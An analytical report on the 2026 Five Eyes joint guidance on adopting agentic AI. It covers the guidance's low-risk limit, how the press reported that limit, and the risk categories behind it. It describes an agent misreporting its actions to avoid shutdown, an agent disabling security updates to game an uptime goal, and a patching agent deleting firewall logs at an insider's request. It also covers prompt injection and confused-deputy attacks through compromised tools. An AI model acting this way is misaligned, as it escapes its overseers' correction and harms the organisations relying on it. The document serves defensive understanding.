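# The Five Eyes advice on careful adoption of agentic AI and how industry received it

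## AI agents, the six agencies and their earlier advice

An AI agent is software built on a language model that plans and takes actions through other programs, often without a person approving each step. On 1 May 2026, six cybersecurity agencies from the countries in the Five Eyes intelligence partnership (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) published joint advice for organisations that build, sell or run agents. The advice, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* ("the guidance"), lists the Australian Signals Directorate first and the other five agencies as co-authors. Its most restrictive sentence would limit agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

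The same agencies had been publishing on AI security since 2023, mostly about models that produce an answer for a person to use. Software that acts on its own answers raises different problems, which the agencies took up slowly.

### How an agent works

A chatbot returns text and a person decides what to do with it, whereas in an agent, other software carries out the model's output. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors use this difference to distinguish agentic from generative AI. They list five parts of an agent: the language model, external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows.

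Suppose an office manager asks an agent to set up a meeting with a supplier next week. The language model interprets the request, and the planning workflow breaks it into steps: find free slots, write to the supplier, wait for an answer, and book a room. The calendar and the inbox are the data sources. The tools are the programs the agent uses to send the email and create the calendar entry. Without them, the model could only suggest a draft. Memory holds what happened earlier, such as the supplier turning down Tuesday, so that the agent doesn't offer that day again. The supplier's reply is a "trigger", the agencies' word for a condition on which an agent acts, and the agent resumes the task without further prompting from the manager.

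The manager did not specify a day or a wording. Agents differ from older language-model systems partly because they work towards loosely stated goals over many steps. The agencies give the example "minimise downtime for this server", a goal an agent could pursue in many ways, some of them bad. Some agents can also create further agents to handle parts of a task.

People still choose the goals, triggers and permissions, and the permissions determine much of what can go wrong. A model with authority to pay invoices poses a very different risk from the same model with read access to one calendar.

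How much human involvement an AI agent can have depends on the definition. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's notice about the guidance, *Joint guidance on the careful adoption of agentic artificial intelligence services*, describes agents as acting "without human intervention". Taken literally, that would exclude an agent that stops to ask for approval. In the full guidance, the agencies write that agents should work without *continuous* human intervention, which is the better definition, since much of their advice concerns where to require human approval.

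### Four security terms

**Prompt injection** means hiding instructions in text that a model reads, so that it follows them instead of its user. The meeting agent has to read incoming email to do its job, and its model receives both the manager's request and the supplier's message as text, which an attacker can exploit. The Australian Signals Directorate classes the technique as an input manipulation attack, and the example in the guidance is a phishing email whose hidden prompt leads an email-monitoring agent to download malware. Sending a message that the agent will read may be enough, without stealing a password first.

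**Least privilege** means giving a user or program only the access its task needs. The agencies describe two ordinary breaches: a calendar bot that can see everybody's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. Least privilege limits the damage from a successful prompt injection but does not prevent one.

**Zero trust** is an approach to security in which the system checks every request and doesn't trust a user or program just because it is inside the network. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), which the US National Security Agency wrote with CISA, the FBI and allied agencies, describes it as a mindset that "assumes a breach is inevitable or has already occurred". Under zero trust, the system checks an agent's authority at every action instead of once at start-up.

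**Human in the loop** designs require a person to approve or review certain actions. The meeting agent might book rooms freely but wait for the manager's approval before sending anything outside the company.

### What the agencies can and cannot order

The six agencies that wrote the advice are the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (the Cyber Centre), and the National Cyber Security Centres of New Zealand (NCSC-NZ) and the United Kingdom (NCSC-UK). Five of them are, or belong to, signals-intelligence services, which collect foreign communications and help defend their own country's. The sixth, CISA, is a civilian agency within the Department of Homeland Security.

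The guidance is not binding. A company that hands its payroll to an agent may be ignoring the guidance, but it breaks no rule by that alone. In the disclaimer, the agencies call the material general and accept no liability for reliance on it. They were more explicit in December 2025, when they wrote in CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) that the document did not "impose requirements" and that all actions under it were voluntary.

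Some of the agencies can also issue binding instruments, but these apply to government bodies and not to most private companies. The clearest example is CISA's binding operational directive, which the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2020) for federal information security defines as "a compulsory direction to an agency" to protect federal information and systems. According to CISA, federal agencies must comply, but the directives do not cover national security systems or certain systems of the Defense Department and the intelligence community.

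CISA issued one of these directives, Directive 26-04 on patching software flaws, on 10 June 2026, less than six weeks after the guidance. It gives agencies three days to fix the highest-risk flaws, according to MeriTalk, a news outlet on government technology. The guidance of 1 May, by contrast, sets no deadlines and does not require compliance. The law firm Wiley noted in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) that the directive applies to federal civilian agencies and not to their contractors, although agencies have to review the contracts. Under the statutory definition, CISA could presumably write a directive about AI agents in those agencies.

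Australia's Information Security Manual (ISM) is also advice when taken alone, but a separate policy, the Protective Security Policy Framework (PSPF), gives it force within government. The manual "represents the considered advice" of the Australian Signals Directorate (*Using the Information security manual*, 2026). No one is legally required to follow it unless legislation or a direction from a lawful authority compels them to, according to an earlier edition (Australian Signals Directorate, 2025). Non-corporate Commonwealth entities, which include the main government departments, must apply the PSPF, while for government-owned companies it represents better practice (Protective Security Policy Framework, *Entities that must follow the PSPF*). Technical manuals from the directorate and other specialist agencies sit beneath the framework's requirements and form its "technical backbone", according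 to the law firm Mallesons (*The Protective Security Policy Framework has been updated*).

Advice can therefore become mandatory when another body with the power to impose it adopts it. The guidance's recommendations could become mandatory in the same way if a regulator, a government buyer or a contract required them. The British, Canadian and New Zealand centres also work mainly by advising organisations and helping them respond to attacks, and none of the three is a general regulator of private companies.

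### Earlier advice, 2023 to 2025

The series began in November 2023, when the UK National Cyber Security Centre and CISA published *Guidelines for secure AI system development*. According to CISA (2023), 23 organisations put their names to it, including all six agencies behind the 2026 guidance. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI contributed. The guidelines cover the design, development, deployment and operation of AI systems, and are aimed mainly at providers. Under the guidelines, providers should take responsibility for security further down the supply chain, because users typically lack the visibility or expertise to judge the risks of the systems they use.

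The 2023 guidelines do not mention agents by name, but they advise providers to restrict the possible actions where AI components need to "trigger actions", such as amending files. This advice is sound and anticipates a good deal of what came later, but it does not cover how to choose the restrictions or who should supervise a running agent. The British centre and its partners also asked providers to be confident that AI was the most appropriate way to do the task. The 2026 guidance returns to this question when it suggests considering other remedies for repetitive work.

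The NSA and its partners had earlier advised the builders of AI, and in April 2024 they published advice for organisations that run AI systems built by others. All six agencies took part, together with the FBI. The advice is aimed at organisations that run a model on their own premises or in a private cloud, especially in a "high-threat, high-value" environment. The NSA (2024) said in its press release that the document was intended for owners of national security systems and for defence companies. Much of the advice is about protecting the model from outsiders, for example by isolating its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) to prevent theft.

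The 2024 advice contains little on what a model might do to the systems around it. It also expressly excludes organisations that use AI deployed by others, so it does not cover a company that subscribes to an agent on a vendor's cloud service, however much access to email and files the company gives that agent.

The next document, the NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), came out in May without the Canadian centre as a co-author. It covers the data used to train and operate AI and three risks to that data: an unreliable supply chain, deliberate poisoning, and drift, the gradual divergence of incoming data from what the model learned on. For example, some public training sets are lists of links to images, and when the web domains behind the links expire, an attacker can buy them and swap the content. The agencies estimate that an effective attack can cost as little as $60 in some cases. But the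 sheet has no advice on agents. Its remedies (signed datasets and checks on where data came from) are meant for threats like a poisoned training set, which degrades a model for everybody who uses it. They do little to stop a malicious email in an agent's inbox from redirecting that agent in the middle of a task.

CISA and its partners first defined AI agents in December 2025, in the principles for operational technology (OT), the computer systems that monitor or control physical equipment such as pumps, turbines and breakers. The group included all six agencies that later wrote the agentic AI advice, as well as the FBI and the German and Dutch cyber agencies. The principles describe agents as software that processes data, makes decisions and initiates "autonomous actions" using AI models, and cover them alongside machine learning and language models.

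The Purdue Model is a standard way of layering industrial networks, with sensors and actuators at level 0 and business networks at levels 4 and 5. The agencies' examples place agents and language models at the top, in business processes, and mostly use narrower predictive models in the layers near the machinery. The agencies wrote that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in industrial environments. They also asked operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, partly because problems can escalate before anyone notices.

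This advice was already fairly strict for the operator of a water plant, but it contained little about agents specifically. Its only recommendation specific to them was to add error-checking, and otherwise it treated them as another form of AI. It had little on how to divide permissions among an agent's tools, or on agents that hand work to other agents. It contained no guidance for a bank or hospital that wanted an agent in its ordinary office systems.

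In *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring calls the May 2026 document the first Five Eyes cybersecurity guidance specifically on agentic AI, and the third in a series after guidance from 2023 and 2024. It is the first document devoted to agents, but the firm's series omits its closest predecessor, the December 2025 principles. The agencies had by then defined agents and asked for human control over them in operational technology (OT), where mistakes can injure people. The May 2026 guidance extends to agents in general IT and refers readers back to the principles for governance in OT.

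### Agent use in spring 2026

The agencies assumed that agents were already in use. In the first sentence of the guidance, they describe agentic systems as increasingly operating across critical infrastructure and defence and supporting "mission-critical capabilities". CISA (2026) used similar words in its announcement, but neither text gives a figure. If the description is accurate, some organisations were using agents for more than low-risk tasks before the agencies advised them to keep to such tasks.

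Crowell & Moring reported in May 2026 that American companies were adopting agents "with increasing speed and scale". It cited the research company Gartner, which predicted that the average Fortune 500 company would run 150,000 agents within two years and reported that only 13% of organisations believed they had adequate governance for theirs. The first figure is a forecast, and the second measures confidence in governance rather than how many agents organisations use. Together with the agencies' remarks, these figures make it likely that use was rising in the months before the guidance, including in sensitive settings. They don't show what share of organisations had agents in operation, or how much those agents could do without approval.

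## What the guidance permits and how the agencies' position developed

The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors write in their introduction that organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". In the conclusion, they advise deploying agents incrementally, "beginning with clearly defined low risk tasks". Both sentences permit the same first project, but only the second leaves room for riskier ones later. A bank that plans to let an agent approve refunds next year would have to drop the plan under the first sentence, but could keep it under the second if it started with a safer task.

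### The strict and staged readings

The guidance has a strict reading, in which agents should do only low-risk, non-sensitive tasks for now, and a staged reading, in which they start with low-risk tasks and gain authority as they prove safe.

The wording of the introduction favours the strict reading. It uses "only", whereas the agencies choose weaker words when they want to leave room, for instance when they ask organisations to "consider" other solutions. A passage on design supports the strict reading less than it seems to. It asks developers for controls so that agents approved for low-risk work "cannot autonomously progress into higher-risk activities". Such controls stop an agent from moving to riskier work on its own, but a manager can still approve it for that work.

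The agencies' advice on testing is stronger evidence for the strict reading. They recommend using continuous evaluation to decide when to widen an agent's scope. Five pages later, they warn that gaps in existing evaluation methods can make reliable validation of an agent's security "nearly impossible". If that is right, a company could follow the staged advice in good faith and never gather enough reliable evidence to leave the first stage.

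Still, more of the text supports the staged reading. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend "phased deployment with progressively increasing access and autonomy", which they also call graduated autonomy. They want several agents to agree before a moderate-stakes action, and a person to approve as well when the stakes are high. They also call for a human checkpoint before an agent resets a system, sends data out of the network or deletes critical records, and advise putting "high-risk agents" in separate domains. These rules would have little use if every organisation limited its agents to harmless work.

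There are two fair defences of the strict reading, but neither explains why the agencies would recommend *increasing* an agent's access. First, the agencies knew that agents were already running in critical infrastructure, so they had reason to write for organisations that had gone past the limit. Second, a harmless task can lead to a dangerous action. For example, an agent tidying a shared folder may come across records that the company must keep by law.

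On its web page for the guidance, the lead agency, ASD's ACSC (2026), tells organisations to adopt agents carefully by "deploying incrementally and limiting them to low-risk tasks". These two instructions are consistent if each expansion still involves only low-risk tasks, as when an agent that books meetings for one team later books them for ten. In a blog post of 15 May, which New Business reprinted, the British centre likewise advises organisations to use agents "only for low-risk tasks", and to run tightly bounded pilots and build confidence "before you expand the scope", which could mean adding more tasks or riskier ones.

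The text as a whole fits the staged reading better, with "only" as the rule for now. It is harder to tell who decides when that rule stops applying. In the conclusion, the agencies tie their caution to the state of the whole field, saying that organisations should assume agents may behave unexpectedly "until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature". In the passage on phased deployment, they leave the decision to each organisation, based on its own test results. A hospital might have a year of clean results from its agent while the standards are still immature, and the agencies name no standard, body or date it could use to decide whether to move to the next stage.

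### What counts as low-risk or sensitive

The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors define neither term. They come closest to defining "sensitive" in a passage on data, where they list sensitive information that agents often hold, including users' prompts and goals, the organisation's own data and the keys that give access to other services. By that list every agent handles something sensitive, because every agent receives a prompt or a goal. The agencies can't have meant to rule out all agents, so "non-sensitive tasks" presumably refers to the purpose of the work and not to all the data the agent handles. In the sentence before the limit, though, they warn against broad access, "especially to sensitive data or critical systems", which seems to allow narrow access to both.

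The guidance comes closer to providing a test for risk. The agencies ask organisations, in their advice on human approval, to classify an agent's actions "by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility" and to apply appropriate safeguards. They give no scale or threshold, and they don't explain how to combine the three factors. A minor mistake that nobody can undo might therefore rank above or below a serious one that a backup fixes in an hour.

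The test is used to grade individual actions, but the limit applies to tasks, which can each involve many actions. A cautious organisation would grade a task by the worst action that the agent's permissions allow, because an attacker who plants instructions in the agent's inbox could try to trigger actions its owner didn't intend.

Likelihood is the hardest of the three to estimate. The agencies write that unpredictable behaviour makes it difficult to assess security risks fully before deployment. Whether a task is "low-risk" also depends partly on whether the company counts likelihood by the ticket or by the year. Suppose a support agent handles 200 tickets a day and, once in every 10,000 tickets, sends one customer's details to another. The chance of a mistake on any single ticket is very small, but the agent handles 50,000 tickets over 250 working days, so the company should expect about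 five such mistakes a year.

The agencies also do not specify whether organisations should measure risk before or after adding safeguards, and this gap matters more for the choice between the two readings. For example, using an agent to prepare payments is plainly risky if no person has to release them, but perhaps not if someone does. If safeguards count, enough controls can make almost any task low-risk, and the limit adds little to the rest of the guidance. The strict reading therefore has force only if organisations measure risk before adding safeguards.

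### Five tasks under both readings

The table applies the test to five tasks. The agencies supply no grades, so the grades here are judgements, and another organisation could reasonably choose different ones. A set-point is the value an industrial control system is meant to maintain, such as the pressure in a pipe or the chlorine dose in drinking water.

| Task | Impact of a bad action | Likelihood | Reversibility | Strict reading | Staged reading |
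|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling | Low | Moderate, since outsiders can email the agent | Good | Allowed with a narrow calendar | Allowed as a first stage |
| Support-ticket triage | Low for sorting, high with account access | Moderate to high, since strangers write the tickets | Good for sorting, poor for leaked data | Sorting only | Sorting first, account lookups later |
| Patching | High | Moderate | Mixed | Test machines at most | Test machines first, live systems later with approval |
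| Invoice approval | High | Moderate to high, since fraud pays | Poor after payment | Not allowed | Matching invoices first, then preparing payments for a person to release |
| Plant set-point change | Possibly severe | Hard to estimate | Poor if the process has already changed | Not allowed | Advice to an operator, who makes the change |

Scheduling is the easy case because the office manager can cancel a wrong booking but can't recall an email to a supplier. Still, a calendar can be sensitive, for example if it shows two companies' directors meeting every week before a merger. Scheduling satisfies the strict reading only if the agent sees no calendars beyond those it needs.

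The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners use support-ticket triage to show how a task that looks harmless can be risky. In their scenario, an agent sorts tickets and retrieves account information. An attacker compromises a third-party scheduling component, and the agent keeps relying on permissions it checked only at the start. The attacker then reaches neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. Sorting tickets required none of that access. Under the strict reading, an organisation could let the agent label tickets and leave account lookups to staff. The staged reading would then allow it to add lookups after testing them.

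The agencies describe a hypothetical patching agent with write access across the file system. A malicious insider asks it to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both. An administrator can often roll back a bad patch, but deleted logs are gone unless somebody kept a copy. Under the strict reading, this agent should not run on live systems. However, the test covers only what the agent might do, and leaves out the harm from doing the job more slowly by hand. That omission hardly matters for most office tasks, but it matters a good deal for security work, where leaving a known flaw unpatched is also dangerous.

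Under the strict reading, an agent could not approve invoices, because money is hard to get back. The agencies' procurement scenario ends with an attacker changing contracts and approving payments without setting off alerts. An agent could still compare invoices with purchase orders and flag mismatches, if the company doesn't regard its suppliers' prices as sensitive. Under the staged reading, it could go on to prepare payments, and the company might eventually let it release small ones on its own. The guidance doesn't specify a size limit for these payments.

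The readings of the guidance nearly agree again on the plant set-point. An operator can quickly restore the old value, but cannot recall water that has already left the works with too much chlorine in it. The staged reading could support an agent that suggests a value to the operator. Given the limits on AI control in the agencies' December 2025 principles, it would be a stretch to read the guidance as allowing a final stage in which the agent changes the value alone.

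So the readings differ mainly on the three middle tasks. The ambiguity probably matters in practice because these are ordinary business jobs that offer real savings.

### Doing without an agent

In the introduction, the Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors also ask organisations to look at the whole range of ways to deal with repetitive work, such as cutting back or scrapping "low-value processes", and note that such solutions may carry less risk than agents. The request is mild, because it applies "where possible" and an organisation can satisfy it by considering the alternatives and still buying an agent.

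The agencies name only one alternative in the guidance, which is to cut back or remove a process. The British blog post that New Business carried raises the wider question of whether an organisation could simplify the process, remove it or automate it in a lower-risk way. The obvious lower-risk way is a fixed script, a short program that carries out the same steps every time.

Suppose a clerk copies sales totals from twelve branch spreadsheets into a report every Monday and emails it to the managers. A script can do this as long as the spreadsheets keep their layout. If a branch renames a column, a well-written script stops with an error and somebody fixes it. An agent would probably cope with the renamed column, which is the reason to use one. But it might also pick the wrong column without alerting anyone, or follow an instruction that somebody typed into a cell. The agencies warn that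 agents can take different actions even when the prompts appear identical, so a successful test is weaker evidence that the next run will work than it would be for a script.

A script can do harm, because it holds passwords and a badly written one can delete the wrong folder every night. A script's advantage is that a programmer can read it and work out what it will do before it runs.

The third option is to ask whether anybody reads the report. If the managers stopped opening it years ago, the company can drop it and will have no permissions to manage or logs to watch. This is the safest choice when the work is useless, but some tedious steps are controls. For example, a second signature on an invoice may look like a low-value process even though it helps prevent theft by the first signatory.

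The agencies describe the tasks agents can automate as "repetitive, well-defined and low-risk", but a script usually works best for those tasks. Anyone who follows both this limit and the advice on alternatives would give the well-defined tasks to scripts and keep the dangerous ones for people. The agencies don't discuss that this would leave agents with only low-stakes work that has messy input, such as sorting complaints that customers write in their own words. Even there, a company can often avoid giving the model any tools by having it pick a label from a fixed list and using ordinary code to move the complaint to the matching queue. A hidden instruction in the complaint could then cause a wrong label, but it could not make the model send an email or open an account.

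This is good advice for organisations that want agents because competitors have them. It is less useful for a team that has already tried scripts and found the inputs too varied for them, because the agencies do not explain how to weigh an agent's extra risk against the work saved.

### How the agencies and the press reported the limit

Only the Australian and British summaries include the low-risk limit, so readers who saw only the announcements could easily have missed it. CISA left it out of its bulletin of 1 May, which covers restricted access, layered defences, threat modelling and monitoring. The NSA (2026) said in its press release that the guidance recommends "deploying agentic AI incrementally", without the word "only", and called agents "a powerful tool". The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's May notice and the New Zealand centre's page presenting the Australian Signals Directorate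 document also omit the limit.

Journalists reported the "only" sentence in at least four ways. Cybersecurity Dive quoted it word for word. Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance* replaced "only" with "primarily", and Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI* put "ideally" in front of it. Both changes allow exceptions that the original does not.

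Other outlets presented the staged reading as if it were all of the advice. TechInformed wrote that organisations should start with low-risk, non-sensitive tasks "before expanding agent autonomy", and CDO Magazine also described starting with low-risk uses. MeriTalk's *CISA Offers Guide for Careful Agentic AI Adoption* went furthest, describing teams learning how agents behave "before expanding to more critical applications". The agencies write of expanding access, autonomy and scope, but never of moving agents into critical applications, though that is a fair guess at where increasing autonomy leads.

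At the other end, ITPro's *Five Eyes agencies sound alarm over risky agentic AI deployments* summarized the guidance as "only use it where strictly necessary". This is stricter than the guidance and applies a different test. The agencies would allow an agent to book a meeting room, though using one for that is hardly ever necessary, and a necessary task may still be too dangerous to hand to an agent. ITPro gave the advice on alternatives more prominence than most, and its wording may have been meant to combine that advice with the limit.

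Managers could cite the same six agencies for different decisions, depending on which coverage they read. A manager who read MeriTalk could believe that a successful trial was enough to move on to critical systems, while one who read ITPro might not have started the trial.

### The Canadian edition

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security issued its own web edition of the guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), on 21 July and last modified it on 10 September. This edition keeps unchanged the advice that organisations should "only" use agents for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and the suggestion about eliminating low-value processes.

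The sentence just before the limit differs between the two versions. In May the agencies recommended adopting agents "with security in mind, assessing its use" and never granting broad access. In the Canadian edition they keep the ban on broad access but recommend adopting agents "cautiously by carefully assessing its use". The new wording is slightly more careful and makes assessment the means of being cautious instead of one item in a list, but the two versions seem to permit the same projects.

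A second change slightly narrows the definition of agents. The May text describes them as relying on "an AI model, such as an LLM" (a large language model), while the Canadian text describes them as relying on an LLM. Both versions concentrate on language models anyway.

The edition is modest evidence that the limit still applied in September. An agency reissuing a joint text would probably not rewrite its main recommendation without its partners' agreement, so the Canadian centre could have kept the sentence without reconsidering it. But the editors changed the neighbouring sentence and kept the word "only". If the centre had come to see the word as a mistake, it could easily have softened it or added a note then.

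### Official support for adoption

CISA presented the guidance from the start as help for organisations that want to adopt AI. Its acting director, Nick Andersen, said CISA "is committed to supporting the US's adoption of AI", provided that adoption is secure and fits President Trump's cyber strategy. The press release, which appears in HSToday's *CISA and Partners Release Guide to Secure Adoption of Agentic AI*, uses "secure" in its heading where the guidance uses "careful". The British centre wrote of encouraging "responsible, thoughtful, and scalable adoption", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. On 20 May the NSA (2026) published design advice on the Model Context Protocol, a common message format that AI systems use to communicate with other services. Its stated aim was to reduce risk while "supporting safe innovation".

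These statements are compatible with the limit, since an agency can favour adopting AI in general and still want agents kept away from payroll. "Scalable" is in slight tension with "only for low-risk tasks", but a company can scale up low-risk work. The statements also show that the agencies were not trying to discourage agents altogether, which counts against ITPro's version.

On 22 June, the heads of all six Five Eyes cyber security agencies behind the May guidance, including Andersen, issued a joint statement, *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026). They told business leaders that AI was about to transform attack and defence, and that "the timeline is not years, it is months". They wanted organisations to reduce the number of exposed systems, patch faster, deal with unsupported software, tighten access and rehearse for incidents. They also wanted organisations to use AI, since attackers already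 did and "defenders must do the same".

The June statement does not mention agents. It lists four uses for AI in security operations: finding vulnerabilities earlier, improving software, monitoring for unusual behaviour and responding faster to incidents. A tool that reports to a person can do most of the work in the first three without acting on its own. An organisation could therefore follow the statement while using agents only for scheduling, and in that sense the two documents concern different uses of AI.

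Both documents apply to faster incident response. Mistakes in disconnecting an infected server from the network or resetting it can do serious harm, and in May the agencies called for human approval of system resets. A security team can follow both documents by letting AI detect the attack and propose a response for a person to order, but the team can then respond only as fast as that person. If the team gives the work to an agent instead, the agent will probably need to read logs from across the company, which is hardly a non-sensitive task. This breaches the strict reading. It fits the staged reading if the team got there through smaller steps, but "months, not years" leaves little time for them.

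The same tension applies to patching. The agency heads asked for faster patching in June, the same month as CISA's patching directive. Agents are one way to do this, but the agencies' example in May was a patching agent that deleted the firewall logs.

Both documents give efficiency little weight as a reason for taking risks. In May the agencies put containment and reversibility ahead of "efficiency gains". In June their heads urged leaders to use AI to strengthen defence, "not just improve efficiency". Neither document contains a rule accepting more risk from an agent that guards the network than from one that saves a clerk's time, although such a rule would be consistent with both. The "only" sentence in May has no exception for security work.

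### From Cyber Shield to December 2026

After the June statement, the agencies described their own plans in different terms. New Zealand's centre was already using the most advanced models to inform its response to the risks, according to NCSC-NZ's *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action*. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) promised in a separate June statement to assess emerging capabilities that could strengthen Canada's defences. Both are compatible with the May limit, since an agency can test a model without giving it control of anything important.

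Britain's plan goes well beyond that. In July the National Cyber Security Centre announced Cyber Shield, a national system of agents that would find and fix weaknesses across government networks and critical infrastructure, according to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*. "Red" agents would look for weaknesses and "blue" agents would defend against attacks. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* says the system's requirements include agents that discover and mitigate vulnerabilities autonomously, "beyond human scale". Computer Weekly reported that Peter Haigh, the centre's deputy chief technology officer, envisaged agents doing this without necessarily needing human intervention.

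That is clearly not a low-risk, non-sensitive task. Two months after co-writing the May limit, one of the agencies was planning to exceed it on a national scale. However, Cyber Shield was still a plan, and it had conditions. Its first requirement is reliable and explainable AI that defenders can use confidently in live systems, and the agents are to work under the control of individual organisations. This fits an expansive version of the staged reading. On the strict reading, the plan is consistent with the guidance only if "for now" has ended before the agents start work. Cyber Shield is the best evidence that at least one of the six agencies regards the limit as temporary.

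The British centre did not relax its advice to others despite the plan. On 20 August it published interim advice after several incidents in which AI models acted without authorisation. It told organisations to work out first how much autonomy a system needs, then to use sandboxes (closed environments that separate an agent from other systems), human oversight and tight access controls. Formal guidance was to replace the post later, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. Asking how much autonomy a system needs is more useful to its designer than asking whether the task is low-risk, because the designer can answer the first question by removing permissions one at a time.

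In September, Dave Chismon argued that defenders can't simply copy attackers. NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* starts from the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers have technical problems and defenders have political ones. The attackers' problems include finding out whether an exploit exists and how to avoid detection. Chismon still argued that defenders could do much to benefit from agents. The same month, ASD's ACSC published separate Australian advice on the software around a model, in *ASD releases new guidance on the agentic AI harnesses*.

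By autumn the agencies were also worried about attackers' use of agents. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Cyber threat bulletin* (2026), published in late October, covers how agentic AI accelerates cyber attacks. This threat strengthens the June argument for using AI in defence, but it does not make an organisation's own agents any safer. An organisation that takes both concerns seriously therefore has reason to adopt AI quickly but also to wait.

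The most recent advice covers how to contain agents by restricting their access and limiting the damage when something goes wrong. In *U of T and Vector researchers create AI agent containment guidelines*, Kervin (2026) reported on 4 December that researchers at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute had produced these new Canadian federal recommendations. Containment is useful on either reading of the guidance, because an organisation that keeps to low-risk tasks may have misjudged one of them, and one that means to go further needs containment before every step.

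## The risks behind the advice and the evidence for them

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies sort the risks of agents into five categories: privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure and accountability. They explain these mostly through invented scenarios and offer no measurements. Other sources, some older than the guidance, provide some of the missing evidence, but they cover some categories much better than others.

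### The five categories

Privilege risks come from the access an agent holds. An agent can get too much access through a careless initial grant, or later by inheriting the rights of a role set up for another purpose. Identity is part of the same problem. Agents prove who they are to other software with secret keys, and if five agents share one key that never changes, a thief who copies it can pass for any of them. Monitoring software tuned to the agents' normal behaviour may not raise an alarm until the thief does something plainly abnormal.

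Design and configuration risks concern where and when a system enforces its limits. If a system checks only once that an agent may read customer accounts, the agent can still read them after a manager withdraws that right, and so can anyone who has taken control of the agent. The agencies' ticket-sorting agent fails in this way, and weak separation between agents makes the damage worse.

Behaviour risks cover agents that do something their owners didn't intend. One is specification gaming, in which an agent meets the letter of its goal but defeats the purpose. In the agencies' example, an agent with the goal of maximising uptime turns off security updates because they require reboots. The agencies also include deception, such as an agent misreporting its actions to avoid shutdown, and attacks such as prompt injection. The category is very broad. Taking a bad shortcut unprompted and following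 an attacker's hidden instructions have different causes, so evidence that agents do one is not evidence that they do the other.

Structural risks arise from the connections between agents and tools. The agencies describe a scenario in which no single bug explains the failure. A small flaw in coordination makes several agents keep replanning and handing vague subtasks to each other until the system runs short of resources. Some agents then partly fail and produce false outputs, which others accept as true. One agent picks a malicious tool whose reply contains instructions, and these spread because the agents trust each other's messages. The agencies also warn of "squatting", where an attacker publishes a malicious tool under a legitimate or similar name and waits for an agent to pick it up.

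Accountability risks appear after something has gone wrong. Suppose one agent plans a payment, another fetches the supplier's details and a third sends the money to the wrong account. Each agent's log may show a reasonable step, and the logs are long and repetitive. Running the same prompt again may produce a different action, so an investigator can't count on reproducing the error. Poor accountability delays the discovery of the first mistake and makes a second one more likely.

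### The procurement agent

In the agencies' most useful scenario, a company lets an agent approve purchases and write to vendors. To avoid delays, the company gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. It reviews these permissions once, when the agent starts work.

Over time, other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's outputs. The agencies don't describe this reliance in detail, but a payments agent might treat the procurement agent's approval as proof that somebody had checked the invoice.

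An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow, such as a currency converter, which nobody guarded closely because it can't make payments. Through this tool, the attacker sends the agent carefully worded requests. The agent has the authority to carry them out, so the attacker uses it to change contracts and approve payments. No alert goes off because the agent is allowed to do these things, and the logs record the procurement agent approving a payment, as it does every day.

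Security specialists call this pattern a **confused deputy**: an attacker tricks a trusted program into using its high privileges for someone who lacks them. Here, the agent is the deputy. An ordinary access check passes because the agent is allowed to approve payments, but the check doesn't establish who wanted the payment.

Conventional software can also be a confused deputy, but an attacker usually has to find a flaw in how a particular program handles requests, whereas an agent could take almost anything it reads as a request.

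The procurement agent's broad access matters most in this scenario, because the attacker could use it to approve payments even if other agents didn't trust that agent. If the agent had no financial permissions, the attacker would control only a currency converter and an agent that could do little with the converter's output.

The patching agent that deletes firewall logs is another confused deputy, although the agencies list it as a behaviour risk. An insider outside the privileged IT group asks for the deletion, and the agent complies because its own permissions allow it. The model follows the prompt exactly, so the scenario would fit equally well under privilege risks.

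### How much hypothetical scenarios can support

The guidance contains no incident counts, probabilities or estimates of losses. The agencies write that organisations "often grant permissions too broadly" but give no figure. CyberScoop's *US government, allies publish guidance on how to safely deploy AI agents* reported that, according to the guidance, most organisations give agents far more access than they can safely monitor, although the agencies made no such estimate.

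Whether this weakens the case for caution depends on the specific advice. Advice to narrow an agent's permissions hardly requires knowing how likely the scenario is, because following it usually takes little effort and the scenario alone shows how broad permissions can turn a small compromise into a large one.

Read strictly, the guidance limits agents to low-risk tasks, so an organisation gives up whatever a riskier agent would have saved. Suppose an invoice agent would save a company $200,000 a year and a successful fraud would cost it $5 million. On those numbers alone, the agent is worth having if the yearly chance of fraud is below 4%. The guidance doesn't help the company decide whether the real chance is 0.1% or 10%, so the strict reading rests more on judgement than on evidence.

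In the agencies' defence, agents were new in early 2026 and there were few incidents to count. The agencies may also know of cases they can't publish, but a company can't use those in its own calculations.

### Prompt injection in public competitions

The best measurements concern prompt injection, because researchers can pay people to attempt it and count the successes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest in which almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to violate policies, and more than 62,000 succeeded. Indirect attacks, which hide instructions in material that the agent retrieves, worked much better than direct attacks, which type them to the model. For breaches of confidentiality, indirect attacks succeeded 29.8% of the time and direct attacks 7.8%.

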